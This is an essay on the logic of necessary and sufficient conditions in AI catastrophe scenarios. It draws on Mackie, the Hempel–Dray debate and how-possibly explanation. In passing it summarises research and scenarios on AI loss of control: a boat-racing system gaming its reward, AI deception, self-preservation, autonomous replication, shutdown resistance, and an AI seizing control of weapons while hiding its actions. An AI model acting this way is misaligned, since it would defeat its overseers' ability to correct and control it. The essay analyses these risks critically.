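# Necessary and sufficient conditions in the justification of AI catastrophe scenarios

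## What are necessary-condition and sufficient-condition justifications?

A catastrophic AI failure is an event or process in which AI systems cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control over the future. None has happened, so people who think one could happen argue through scenarios, which describe the steps that could lead to such a failure. A scenario can be a single sentence or a month-by-month story. Whether a reader thinks it justifies the worry depends on what the reader thinks a scenario has to prove.

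A sufficient-condition justification is an argument that a set of conditions would guarantee the catastrophe and that we should expect every one of them to hold. A necessary-condition justification is a more limited argument that something the catastrophe requires, usually something a doubter believes is missing, is present or could be.

### Oxygen, fuel and ignition

A necessary condition is something without which the outcome cannot occur. A sufficient condition is a thing or set of things that guarantees the outcome. For example, oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire because the fire cannot burn without it. Oxygen is not sufficient, since nearly every room contains oxygen without being on fire. Oxygen, fuel and a source of ignition are together sufficient, at least if the fuel is dry, the ignition is hot enough and nobody intervenes.

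Preventing a fire therefore requires removing only one necessary condition, whichever is easiest. Engineers who work with concentrated oxygen can't remove the oxygen, so they control heat and choose materials that resist ignition. To predict a fire, however, one needs to know that the whole set of conditions will be present.

The conditions in a scenario have to be causal, but the word "if" can also introduce evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* distinguishes reasons why something happens from reasons for thinking that it happens. If a smoke alarm is ringing, there is probably a fire, but the alarm didn't cause it. Likewise, a survey in which many AI researchers expect disaster may be a reason to think disaster is likely, but it wouldn't be one of the causes.

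Everyday talk of causes fits neither definition very well. In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie imagined a house fire that experts blame on a short-circuit. The short-circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have burned the house. It wasn't sufficient either, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right spot. It was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were sufficient together, and other sets would also have been sufficient. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

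Notice that the missing sprinkler belongs to the set. Absences count. Mackie's full account of what it takes to get a fire, slightly simplified, looks like this:

(A and B and not C) or (D and E and F) or (G and H and I) or ...

A is the short-circuit, B the inflammable material and C the sprinkler. Each bracket is a set of conditions that together suffice for the fire, none of them redundant. The whole string, if complete, is both necessary and sufficient for the fire. Safety engineers draw the same structure as a fault tree, in which AND gates join the conditions inside a bracket and OR gates join the brackets. They call each bracket a minimal cut set. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this method, which comes from the nuclear industry. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applied it to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable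 than any human.

### Four conditions for an AI catastrophe

In a simple AI scenario, a system is capable enough to do enormous damage, has access to something dangerous, and acts harmfully, and people fail to stop it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses nearly the same breakdown for loss of control. It lists sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity, and then discusses oversight. It states that capability alone is not sufficient. The deployment environment matters separately because the same model can be harmless in one setting and worrying in another. For example, a system that can create new cloud computing resources has opportunities for harm that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

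An AI system might act harmfully because it is misaligned, meaning that it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, retell a well-known, small-scale example. Designers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for in-game points. Although nobody had asked it to do anything malicious, the system learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning.

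Researchers disagree about whether misalignment is a necessary condition of losing control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, hold that alignment with the developers' aims is sufficient for control but not necessary, since good enough safety measures might also control a misaligned system. If alignment is sufficient for control, then misalignment is necessary for losing it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, disagree. They argue that loss of control requires a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and capabilities to cause it, and also a catalyst. The catalyst can be misalignment, but it can also be a malfunction, which might still occur even if somebody solved the alignment problem. Much of this disagreement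 is probably about definitions, because Uuk and colleagues count a system as aligned only if it pursues the intended objectives robustly, and a system that malfunctions badly enough arguably doesn't. Still, a safety team would look for different things depending on which definition it used.

### What each proof establishes

Proving just one of the four conditions, for example that a system is capable enough, rules out the objection that no AI could do such damage. It doesn't show that the catastrophe is possible, because one of the other conditions might be impossible to meet.

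Much of the experimental evidence is of this piecemeal kind. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system copying itself to other machines), and graded how well each study measured what it set out to measure. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating may be out of date for current ones. Uuk and colleagues also assessed each property separately, and they list the lack of any model of the properties' joint effect as a limitation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly treats recent experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component capabilities rather than about full loss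 of control.

Uuk and colleagues call the eight properties necessary for loss of control in their executive summary, but in their introduction they say only that the properties contribute to it. The difference matters because one of the eight, situational awareness (roughly, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), was rated "weakly implausible". If situational awareness were strictly necessary, evidence against it would also be evidence against loss of control, and the overall verdict would be hard to maintain. The verdict makes more sense if the properties only contribute.

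Next, suppose someone shows for each of the four conditions that it could hold. This is still not enough. A coin can land heads and can land tails, and no single toss does both. With C, A, H and F for capability, access, harmful action and failure to stop the system, and ◇ for "it is possible that":

◇C, ◇A, ◇H and ◇F do not entail ◇(C and A and H and F).

Suppose operators give dangerous equipment only to systems confined so tightly that the operators can always halt them. In that world, some systems have dangerous access and others escape their operators' control, but no system does both. The scenario requires joint possibility, meaning that its conditions can all hold together.

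Some critics argue that the conditions a catastrophe scenario requires exclude each other. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk down into premises, reconstructs such an argument by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In this reconstruction, existential-risk stories contradict themselves because the machine has to be capable enough to destroy the world, yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following throws it off course. This doesn't look right as a general claim, since the boat-racing system was good at getting points, which was the wrong goal. But that toy case doesn't settle whether a system able to do enormous damage could also skillfully pursue the wrong goal.

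If the four conditions can all hold together and are jointly sufficient for the catastrophe, then the catastrophe can happen. How likely it is remains a separate question, and multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions to answer it has its own difficulties.

The hardest thing to prove is that all four conditions will hold. This requires a forecast of what engineers will build, what access companies and governments will grant, how the systems will behave and how well the people in charge will respond. The four conditions must also be sufficient for the catastrophe, and whether they are depends on what "people fail to stop it" means. If it means that people fail to prevent the catastrophe, the conditions suffice by definition and the claim is uninformative. If it means that nobody switches the system off in time, the conditions may suffice for terrible harm but not for the catastrophe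 itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes this point about human extinction. People live scattered across the planet and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so an argument for extinction must also explain why survival and adaptation would fail. Similarly, a claim that humans would permanently lose control must explain why they could never regain it.

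Few authors claim to have such a proof. Bales and colleagues advise readers to take the arguments they review as meant to show that the conclusions are plausible, not proven or very probable.

### Conditions of a scenario and conditions of the outcome

A condition can be necessary for one scenario without being necessary for catastrophe. People slide from one to the other quite easily.

Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, wrote in Scientific American in 2025 about his team's study of whether AI could wipe out humankind. The team identified four things that a "superevil" AI would need to do. It would have to set itself the goal of causing extinction, gain control of key physical systems, such as those that launch nuclear weapons, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep going without human support. The team concluded that the AI would fail if it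 lacked any one of these.

This seems reasonable as an account of that project, but the project assumes an AI that aims for human extinction. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort futures in which all or almost all humans die by who intended the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, an AI, or nobody. In four of these five categories, no AI needs to aim for extinction. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) likewise count malicious use by people, competitive races and organizational failures among the main sources of catastrophe.

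The four-condition example has the same limit. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual route on which people and institutions hand over one decision after another, each time for decent reasons, until they can no longer realistically take the decisions back. No system has to do anything that looks like an attack. Sienicki and Sienicki also list ingredients for an autonomous AI disaster, including capability, autonomy, access and weak safeguards, but say these are neither a universal checklist nor sufficient.

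Whether a condition is necessary also depends on how the outcome is defined. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, defines loss of control as requiring an AI system with both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) instead defines control as setting and achieving goals, so people can lose some control through the behaviour of AI far below superintelligence. A condition that is necessary under the *SysAdmin* definition is therefore not necessary under this looser one, which also covers many outcomes that are not catastrophes.

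In Mackie's formula, removing a condition found in only one scenario eliminates that scenario's bracket but leaves the others. Critch and Tsimerman likewise conclude that human survival requires preventing all five of their pathways. A condition is necessary for the outcome itself only if it appears in every bracket, and a single safeguard against such a condition would block every scenario.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) formalises an argument that treats human frailty as a necessary condition of AI posing existential risk. On this argument, reducing the relevant frailty reduces the risk, and since there are other good reasons to reduce frailty, there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover. The problem is that "frailty" is ambiguous. If it covers every human limitation, including the inability to foresee what a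 trained system will do, the premise is close to trivially true, but reducing frailty would then include much of the work on takeover that the argument is supposed to make unnecessary. If it covers only familiar vices such as greed and carelessness, the premise needs a defence, because careful people might also lose control of a system they didn't understand.

### Two standards for one scenario

The dispute is about which kind of justification a catastrophe scenario needs, and it resembles one between the philosophers William Dray and Carl Hempel over explanation in history. On the stricter standard, the author has to give conditions sufficient to bring about the catastrophe, ideally backed by laws of AI development. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs Andreessen's position as a strict one, on which claims without testable hypotheses or predictive models are religious speculation and extraordinary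 claims need extraordinary proof. On the looser standard, the author has to show only that the catastrophe could occur, usually by showing that some supposed obstacle is absent. Critch and Tsimerman present their stories as possible, not inevitable, and wrote them down because people in policy debates keep asking "But how?" Vermeer's team began somewhere in between. According to the opening of his article, available on the magazine service Magzter, their hypothesis was that no scenario can be described in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat. A single scenario would refute that hypothesis, but it would have to establish the threat conclusively, which is a demanding requirement.

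The choice of standard matters because the same scenario can meet one and fail the other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) works through a fictional story in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons, builds drones and drives humanity extinct. The paper acknowledges that some readers may find the exact path unrealistic, but uses the story because it directs attention to two conditions people could try to remove, namely that anyone builds a superintelligent system and that the system is misaligned. The story fails as a sufficient-condition justification because nothing in it shows that these steps will happen. It may well succeed as an answer to someone who says that no such path exists, provided the steps can all occur together.

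## Where does the distinction between how possibly and how actually come from?

In 1942, Hempel proposed that historians explain an event as physicists do, by showing that it followed from earlier circumstances and general laws. Dray objected in 1957 that historians often explain an event well enough by showing that it could have happened. Hempel's requirement is close to the demand for sufficient conditions, while Dray defended accounts that name only one or two necessary conditions.

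Dray contrasted explaining "how-possibly" with explaining "why-necessarily". Later philosophers of science contrasted "how-possibly" with "how-actually" instead, so the comparison was with what did happen rather than what had to happen. Someone who says that a story shows how a disaster could happen may have either contrast in mind.

### Hempel's covering-law model

Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) introduces the model with an example from washing dishes. The philosopher John Dewey took some glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, and then shrank back inside. Dewey explained that the glasses had trapped cool air. The hot glass warmed the air, which expanded and pushed the soap film outwards. Then the glass and the air cooled, and the bubbles receded.

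Hempel read this explanation as an argument whose conclusion is that the bubbles would behave as they did:

C₁, C₂, ..., Cₖ (particular facts)
L₁, L₂, ..., Lᵣ (general laws)
Therefore E (the event to be explained)

The particular facts include the temperature of the suds and the puddle of soapy water on the plate. The laws include the gas laws and the laws of heat exchange. General laws used in this way are called covering laws, which gives the "covering-law model" its name. In the strict version of the model, the laws and facts together entail the event, E, while in the statistical version they make it highly probable.

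The laws in an explanation must be needed to derive its conclusion. "The bubbles expanded and then receded, so the bubbles expanded" is a valid argument, but it explains nothing. A true generalisation isn't always a law, either. Hempel imagined a school board whose members in 1964 all happen to be bald. Harry Smith's seat on the board doesn't explain his baldness, and a man with hair wouldn't become bald by joining. But from the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure, we can also infer what would have happened to an unheated cylinder of oxygen if someone had heated it. Hempel used this test, which he took from Nelson Goodman, but he admitted that it falls short of a definition of a law. Anyone who proposes laws of AI development faces the same problem of distinguishing laws from accidental generalisations.

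If the premises entail the event, someone who had known them in advance could have predicted it. Hempel concluded that every such explanation is a potential prediction. For example, Galileo knew that a lift pump can't raise water more than about 34 feet, and his pupil Torricelli explained this by the weight of the air pressing on the water in the well. The same explanation implied that air would hold up a column of mercury, which is about 14 times as heavy as water, to a height of 34/14 feet, or a little under two and a half. Torricelli tested this and found that it was correct. The explanation also implied that the column would be shorter at high altitude, where there is less air overhead. Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed this by carrying a mercury barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme, a mountain in central France.

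Hempel extended this by requiring any rationally acceptable explanation of an event, including a statistical one, to show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability. He was less sure of the converse, that every good prediction is also a potential explanation. For example, experiments can give strong grounds for believing that a chemical inhibits the growth of cancer cells without explaining why it does.

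The link between explanation and prediction is weaker in practice than it sounds. Astronomers who predict where Mars will be must assume that no unexpected comet will hit it, which is an assumption about the future. Hempel therefore warned that even deterministic laws don't let us forecast from present facts alone.

Sometimes, too, the decisive fact comes to light only after the event. The philosopher Michael Scriven gave the example of a man who kills his unfaithful wife out of jealousy. People might have known beforehand that he was jealous, but only the killing shows them that he was jealous enough to kill. The example is consistent with Hempel's view, since he claimed only that the explanation would have served as a prediction if somebody had had the information in time. But it means that an explanation that meets Hempel's standard may be useless to a forecaster.

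### The catch at twenty feet

In *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, the sixth chapter of *Laws and Explanation in History*, Dray (1957) began with a baseball story from a popular magazine. A radio announcer in Victoria, British Columbia, described a long fly ball that was going to hit high up on the fence, then said that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't work out how he had done it. The spectators could have told them that he had run up the ladder to the scorekeeper's platform at the back of centre field and caught the ball twenty feet above the ground.

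The listeners were asking how the fielder could have reached the ball at all. A covering law doesn't answer that, because they already knew that fielders in league baseball usually catch long fly balls and were still puzzled. Learning the fielder's motives wouldn't help either. If he had been lazy all season, the threat of a salary cut might explain why he suddenly made an effort, but not how he could reach the ball.

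In Dray's analysis, the listeners are puzzled because they have good reason to believe two things that seem incompatible. The catch looks impossible because fielders can't jump twenty feet into the air, but it presumably happened, since the announcer is reliable. The ladder removes the conflict by rebutting the belief, based on what is known so far, that the catch could not occur. We can call such a belief a presumption of impossibility.

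Dray called this explaining how-possibly. Explaining why-necessarily rebuts the opposite presumption, that the event need not have happened, by showing that in the circumstances it had to. The ladder doesn't show that the catch had to happen, because the fielder could have missed a rung or dropped the ball.

The platform explains the catch because it answers the listeners' particular reason for thinking the catch impossible. One might object that they simply had their facts wrong, and that nothing is left to explain once they know about the platform. Dray agreed that the explanation corrects their picture of the facts. But many other facts, such as the fielder's age or the score, would also have corrected or filled in that picture without explaining how the catch was possible.

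Dray also gave an example that involves no choice, since the fielder's decision to climb might look like a covert defence of free will. A man hears that an avalanche has destroyed the resort he visits every year. He says this is impossible because those hills never have enough snow for a decent day's skiing. Someone then tells him that the winter's snowfall was unprecedented. The structure is the same as in the baseball case, although physical laws may govern everything the snow does.

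Dray found the same pattern in history books. The dissolution of the Short Parliament in 1640 was a puzzle because the king's council decided on it even though the influential Earl of Strafford was opposed. The historian Maurice Ashley's explanation was that Strafford arrived late at the meeting. This shows why Strafford didn't prevent the decision, but not why the council made it.

The presumption can also be that an event was improbable rather than impossible. G. M. Trevelyan wrote that a peaceful settlement in England looked extremely unlikely before James II came to the throne and united the old enemies against himself. By uniting them, James removed the appearance of improbability. The presumed impossibility also needn't be physical. When historical figures act against what we took to be their principles, a historian may explain how they could have done so by showing that their principles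 were different or that they had misread the situation.

Not every answer to a "how" question is a how-possibly explanation. Instructions for changing a tyre describe a method, and a history of how Stalin emerged victorious from the Second World War describes the stages that led to his victory. Dray thought that such a history is closer to explaining why, because a complete account of the stages would make the outcome at least as predictable as an account of its causes would. A detailed catastrophe scenario is a how-possibly explanation in Dray's sense only if it answers some reason for thinking that the events couldn't happen.

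### Is the answer incomplete?

The main objection to Dray is that the ladder is only part of the explanation, a necessary condition that the listeners hadn't known about. On this view, a full explanation would add the other conditions until together they were sufficient for the catch, and would appeal, at least implicitly, to a covering law. How-possibly explanations would then be incomplete why-necessarily explanations.

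Dray granted that the why-question is more fundamental in one respect. After a how-possibly answer, it always makes sense to ask why the event had to happen, but after a why-necessarily answer, asking how the event could have happened makes sense only as a request for more detail. He denied that this makes a how-possibly answer incomplete as an answer to the question asked. A person who hears about the ladder and then demands a set of sufficient conditions has changed the question. He wrote that a theory of explanation shouldn't rest on people who "insist on answering unasked questions".

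If someone asks why an engine failed and is told only that it was running at the time, they can fairly complain that the answer leaves out most of what they asked for, even though running may have been necessary for that kind of failure. Someone who asks how a man could reach a ball twenty feet up has no such complaint when told about the ladder. It is also possible to show that a law that seemed to forbid an event didn't apply without discovering the law that did govern it.

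This seems right, but a how-possibly answer is complete only relative to a particular reason for doubt. The ladder satisfies a listener whose only worry is the height of the fence, but not one who also believes that the fielder had broken his wrist the day before. Dray was careful to claim only that the new facts leave no good reason for supposing that the event could not have happened. This is weaker than claiming that those facts alone prove it could.

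Hempel replied in 1965 by classing how-possibly explanations under the "pragmatic" aspects of explanation, meaning those that depend on who is asking and what they already believe. He did not deny that such explanations exist. He compared explanation to mathematical proof. A beginner may be fully satisfied by an argument that a mathematician would not accept as a proof, and baffled by one that the mathematician finds convincing. Mathematics still needs a concept of proof that doesn't depend on whether anyone is satisfied, and Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that was independent in the same way.

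For example, he recalled a newspaper story about a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. The television stood under the thermostat and warmed it, which switched off the heating. Learning this ended the man's puzzlement. But to say why this fact explains the cold, one has to mention how thermostats work, and that requires general laws, whether or not the man cares about them.

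Hempel's main example of a how-possibly question is how a teaspoon could have melted in a cup of hot punch at a New Year's Eve party if metal doesn't melt at such a low temperature. It might be enough to answer that some metals, such as Wood's alloy, do melt in hot punch. For a full covering-law explanation, one might establish that this spoon was one of those made from Wood's alloy for practical jokers.

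Hempel also discussed cases in which the event seemed merely improbable. For example, the liner Andrea Doria sank after a collision, although it had the most advanced safety devices and an experienced crew. A person who finds this hard to believe may have some of the facts wrong, or may misjudge how improbable those facts make the sinking. Hempel noted that the person might also be right about both, in which case the explanation consists of further facts that, added to those already known, make the sinking less improbable.

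The philosopher John Passmore had gone further in a review of Dray's book. He claimed that any answer to a how-possibly question, unless it is a mere guess, sketches a why-necessarily explanation. Hempel thought this basically sound, provided that the sketch could also be of an explanation that makes the event probable. But a footnote in Hempel's own book gives a counterexample. Somebody believes that spilling salt is always followed by bad luck within three days, spills some, and has no bad luck. The only available answer to how this was possible is that the belief about salt is false. Hempel accepted that there is no why-necessarily explanation of the person's not having bad luck. So at least some how-possibly questions have complete answers that aren't sketches of anything further, which is most of what Dray wanted to show.

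Hempel had a theory of incomplete explanations, but it doesn't fit Dray's cases very well. What he called a partial explanation accounts for something less specific than the event in question. His example came from Freud, who found that he had written "Thursday, October 20th" among his notes for September. Freud had too few patients that month, one was due on 20 October, and he took the slip to express a wish that she had already come. Even if we accept Freud's theory, it implies only that some slip would express the wish, not that he would write this date. Hempel didn't apply the term to how-possibly explanations, and the ladder isn't a partial explanation in his sense, because it doesn't imply that the fielder would make a catch of any kind. Hempel's explanation sketch, a rough outline that further research could develop into a proper argument, is closer to the objection that Dray was answering.

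Hempel's exchange with Scriven is the clearest example of the dispute over whether a necessary condition explains anything. Scriven pointed out that syphilis is the only cause of paresis, a brain disease. He argued that a patient's earlier syphilis therefore explains the paresis, even though few people with syphilis develop it and nobody could have predicted that this patient would. Hempel replied that, by the same reasoning, buying a ticket would explain why a man won first prize in the Irish sweepstakes.

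That is a hopeless answer to the question "Why did he win?" But if the man is known never to gamble, his sister might ask how he could possibly have won. "A friend gave him a ticket for his birthday" would then be a good answer, and she would need nothing more. Hempel was right about the why-question, but the example doesn't refute Dray's claim about the how-question.

Dray reviewed the objections in 1968 and made some concessions, which he regarded as minor. He kept the general thesis that one or a few necessary conditions can explain an event satisfactorily even when the sufficient conditions are unknown.

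Dray has also been criticized from the other side, for making how-possibly explanations more unusual than they are. *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Wolf?*, an essay on Dray's book published on a University of Turku blog, points out that ordinary causal explanations also name a condition without which the event would not have happened. Its example is the boxer Anthony Joshua's defeat by Andy Ruiz. When we wonder how Joshua could have lost, it helps to learn that he was overconfident and went for a quick knockout. We would get the same sort of information by asking for a cause, but the how-possibly question makes it more obvious which condition to mention.

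The essay adds that these explanations still rely on background generalisations. We have to know that a boxer who goes for an early knockout exposes himself to punches, and the ladder would explain nothing to someone who didn't know what people can do with ladders. On this reading, Dray was so anxious to keep covering laws out of history that he said too little about the general knowledge historians use.

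### Laws about what cannot happen

A note at the back of Dray's book suggests what some of this general knowledge looks like. Hempel had discussed a boy called Tommy who comes down with measles two weeks after his brother and has been near nobody else with the disease. We conclude that he caught it from his brother. Hempel thought the underlying generalisation was statistical, because people who are exposed to measles don't always catch it. Dray answered that it was a strict law of a different form: the only way to catch measles is from someone who already has it. Together with the fact that Tommy has measles and has met no other carrier, this law entails that he got it from his brother, whatever the chance that an exposed child will fall ill.

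The two kinds of law run in opposite directions. With N for exposure to a carrier and E for catching measles:

A sufficient-condition law: if N, then E.
An "only way" law: if not N, then not E.

A 2019 paper in the journal Erkenntnis named laws of the second form "possibilist laws". A possibilist law rules out an event when some necessary condition is absent. The paper also introduced the notion of a permissive condition, which guarantees a necessary condition of the event without guaranteeing the event itself. The scorekeeper's platform and ladder would be an example, assuming the fielder needed something to stand on and nothing else was available. They gave him a way up but did not guarantee that he would make the catch.

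Under this proposal, how-possibly explanations can include laws without predicting the event. The laws can still be tested, because they predict when the event won't occur. A single case of measles in someone not exposed to the virus by another person would refute Dray's law.

However, possibilist laws don't prove that anything is possible. As with the four conditions for an AI catastrophe, N may hold while some other necessary condition for E can't be met. Showing that N holds therefore removes only one reason to rule E out. This limitation doesn't matter in Dray's examples, because the events happened and so must have been possible. The fielder, for instance, did make the catch. We don't have that guarantee for an event nobody has observed, such as an AI catastrophe.

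### From "why-necessarily" to "how-actually"

Over the following decades, most philosophers gave up the covering-law model as a general account of explanation. It faced counterexamples, nobody could say precisely what a law was, and scientists seldom explain things by deduction. "Why-necessarily" lost much of its appeal as the name for a full explanation, since a biologist who explains how a species got its colouring doesn't usually claim that the colouring had to evolve. It was more natural to contrast how-possibly explanations with how-actually explanations, which describe the causes that really produced the event.

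Robert Brandon, a philosopher of biology, drew this distinction in *Adaptation and Environment* (1990). To explain a trait as an adaptation, a biologist needs a lot of information about the past, such as whether the trait was heritable and what advantage it gave in the environment of the time. Some of this information is often conjecture, and Brandon called an explanation that relies on such conjecture a how-possibly explanation. As evidence for the conjectures accumulates, the explanation moves along a continuum until it counts as a how-actually explanation.

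Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) takes a similar view of mechanisms in neuroscience. A how-possibly model describes parts and activities that might produce some phenomenon, though the modeller may have little idea whether the brain contains them. A how-actually model describes the real parts and activities. Craver also described an intermediate kind, how-plausibly models, which fit what researchers already know about the system.

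On this view, how-possibly explanations are unfinished, but in a different way from the one Dray was disputing. The spectators had watched the fielder climb the scorekeeper's ladder, so the explanation was about as well confirmed as an explanation can be, though it didn't show that the catch had to happen. By Brandon's test, the ladder therefore belongs to a how-actually explanation, or at least to part of one.

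*Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* helps to separate these uses. One kind of how-possibly explanation is a potential explanation, usually followed by others that compete with it, as in a detective's first list of theories. Recent writers value such explanations for mapping what is conceivable and put less emphasis on whether they are true. Another kind is a partial explanation, which is meant to establish that a mechanism existed that could produce the event and did, without filling in all the details. The ladder explanation resembles this kind.

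Some philosophers have resisted the idea that how-possibly explanations are only a step toward something better. Patrick Forber argued in 2010 that in evolutionary biology they help determine which hypotheses are serious rivals before anyone tests them against each other. He distinguished "global" explanations, which show that a process such as natural selection could produce a certain kind of outcome, from "local" ones, which show how it could have done so in a particular population given what biologists know about it. Thomas Reydon replied in 2012 that the term covers both genuine explanations and heuristics, meaning conjectures that help researchers look for the actual causes.

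Alisa Bokulich argued in a 2014 paper on "tiger bush", vegetation that grows in stripes across dry landscapes, that whether a model explains how-possibly or how-actually depends partly on how abstractly one puts the question. Ecologists have several models of how the stripes form. Roughly, in all the models plants help their near neighbours and compete for water with plants further off, but the models differ over how this happens. The general pattern of help and competition may be how the stripes actually form, even while each detailed mechanism remains only a possibility. Adding detail therefore doesn't always bring a model closer to the truth.

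Verreault-Julien (2018) offers the clearest alternative to the continuum in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* He holds that how-possibly and how-actually explanations differ in what they claim. The first kind supports the claim that something is a possible explanation, and the second that it is the actual one. Models are evidence for claims of either kind.

A burglary shows why this is an improvement. Suppose a locksmith opens a certain make of lock with a hairpin in all of a hundred trials. That is excellent evidence that a burglar could have entered a flat with such a lock this way, but hardly any evidence that the burglar who robbed a particular flat did. Another hundred trials would strengthen the first claim but not the second. To support the second, we would need evidence from the flat, such as scratches inside the lock. If a how-possibly explanation were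 merely a poorly supported how-actually one, it would be strange that we could support it so well without getting any closer to knowing what happened.

Brandon's continuum still describes a lot of scientific work, as when biologists start with a conjecture about a particular species and collect evidence until they believe it. But people also use possible explanations in other ways.

Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that a very simple model can accurately represent both what is to be explained and what is supposed to explain it, and still offer only a possible explanation. In the burglary, the police may know for certain that a neighbour can pick locks and that someone robbed the flat, but not know whether the neighbour's skill explains the robbery.

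The debate continues in economics, where models are often highly idealised. *How Could Models in Economics Possibly Provide 'How-Actually' Explanations?* (2025) argues that philosophers have concentrated on how-possibly explanations and paid too little attention to how economic models can provide how-actually ones.

A related question is whether a merely possible explanation can give understanding. If understanding an event required knowing its actual causes, the locksmith's demonstration would give us no understanding of the burglary. Verreault-Julien, in *Understanding With Models*, argues that understanding doesn't depend on causal explanation. The tenant at least now understands something about the lock, which is enough to justify buying a better one, whoever the burglar was.

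### Does anything go?

If a how-possibly explanation only has to describe something that might be true, it looks far too easy to produce. Someone who knows very little can come up with any number of them, such as that a ghost might have opened the flat.

The answer depends on whether the possibility is epistemic or objective. Something is epistemically possible for a person if nothing they know rules it out. It is objectively possible if the laws of nature and the relevant circumstances allow it, whatever anyone knows. Suppose a thief is trying to open a safe with a four-digit code. For all he knows, any of 10,000 codes could open it, though only one can. Each time a code fails, he can rule out an epistemic possibility, but which code can open the safe stays the same.

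Epistemic possibility therefore shrinks as knowledge grows. So if a how-possibly explanation is valuable because we can't rule it out, we can get value from sheer ignorance. Verreault-Julien (2023) calls this paradoxical in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*. He is particularly concerned with explanations from deep neural networks, the kind of computer model behind most current AI. The process that justifies such an explanation is opaque, so we may fail to find anything wrong with the explanation because we know so little about the process.

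An event can also be objectively possible when people's beliefs rule it out. Before the radio listeners heard about the platform, their beliefs ruled out a catch at twenty feet, although the catch had just taken place. Dray's presumption of impossibility is about what people think they know, but in his examples it is rebutted by a fact about the world. Likewise, in the 2019 proposal of possibilist laws, the thing to be explained is the epistemic possibility of an event that people had considered impossible, and the explanation consists of laws and conditions that hold whether or not anyone has noticed them.

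So the "anything goes" worry is weak against Dray's own examples. He started from a presumption that was reasonable given what people knew, and he answered it with a ladder, a heavy winter and a late arrival, all of which he took to be real. Saying that the fielder might have been wearing a jet pack would not have explained the catch. The worry is more serious for how-possibly explanations in the later sense, which allows conjectural causes.

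Some conjectures are better supported than others. Hempel's remark that some metals melt in hot punch concerns an objective possibility, which anyone can check by putting Wood's alloy in hot water. The locksmith's trials support the hairpin explanation in the same way, but no comparable evidence supports the ghost. Craver's intermediate category, the how-plausibly model, requires the suggested mechanism to fit what researchers already know about the system. This requirement ties the explanation to evidence that other people can examine, but it is only a partial solution, because almost anything fits when researchers know very little.

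Claims of objective possibility also depend on which circumstances we hold fixed. A fielder can catch a ball twenty feet up if there is a platform, but not otherwise, so the claim that the catch could happen is incomplete until we specify whether there is a platform.

### The two distinctions together

Dray's contrast depends on whether an explanation cites some necessary conditions or a sufficient set. The later contrast between how-possibly and how-actually, as Verreault-Julien draws it, depends on whether the author claims that the conditions could hold or that they did hold. For future events, "did hold" becomes "will hold".

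Suppose a puddle freezes on a clear night when the air temperature never falls below 3 °C. Someone objects that this is impossible because water freezes at 0 °C. There are four kinds of reply.

| | The conditions could hold | The conditions did hold, or will |
|---|---|---|
| **Some necessary conditions** | "The puddle could have cooled to 0 °C, because on a clear night the ground can get colder than the air." | "The puddle did cool to 0 °C. I measured it." |
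| **A sufficient set of conditions** | "The ground may have stayed at −2 °C all night, which is enough to freeze a shallow puddle of fresh water." | "The ground did stay at −2 °C all night, which is enough to freeze a shallow puddle of fresh water, and this one was shallow and fresh." |

Hempel's remark about metals that melt in hot punch belongs at the top left, because it leaves open what the spoon was made of. The scorekeeper's ladder belongs at the top right, because the fielder actually climbed it but it didn't guarantee the catch. A complete, strict covering-law explanation belongs at the bottom right, as does a forecast with the same structure. A conjectured mechanism that would produce the outcome if it existed belongs at the bottom left.

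Calling an account "merely how-possibly" can therefore express two different complaints. The first is that nobody has shown that the conditions hold. More evidence about the case would resolve this complaint, and for the puddle, a thermometer on the ground would be enough. The second is that the conditions wouldn't be enough even if they held. A thermometer reading of 0 °C doesn't resolve this complaint, since a puddle can touch freezing point for a minute and stay liquid. We would need to know how cold the ground must be, and for how long, before a puddle freezes.

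## What must a scenario show to establish that an AI catastrophe is possible?

Dray's radio listeners needed to hear only about the ladder because the fielder had made the catch, so all the other conditions for it must have been met. An AI catastrophe hasn't happened, so we can't assume that its other conditions hold.

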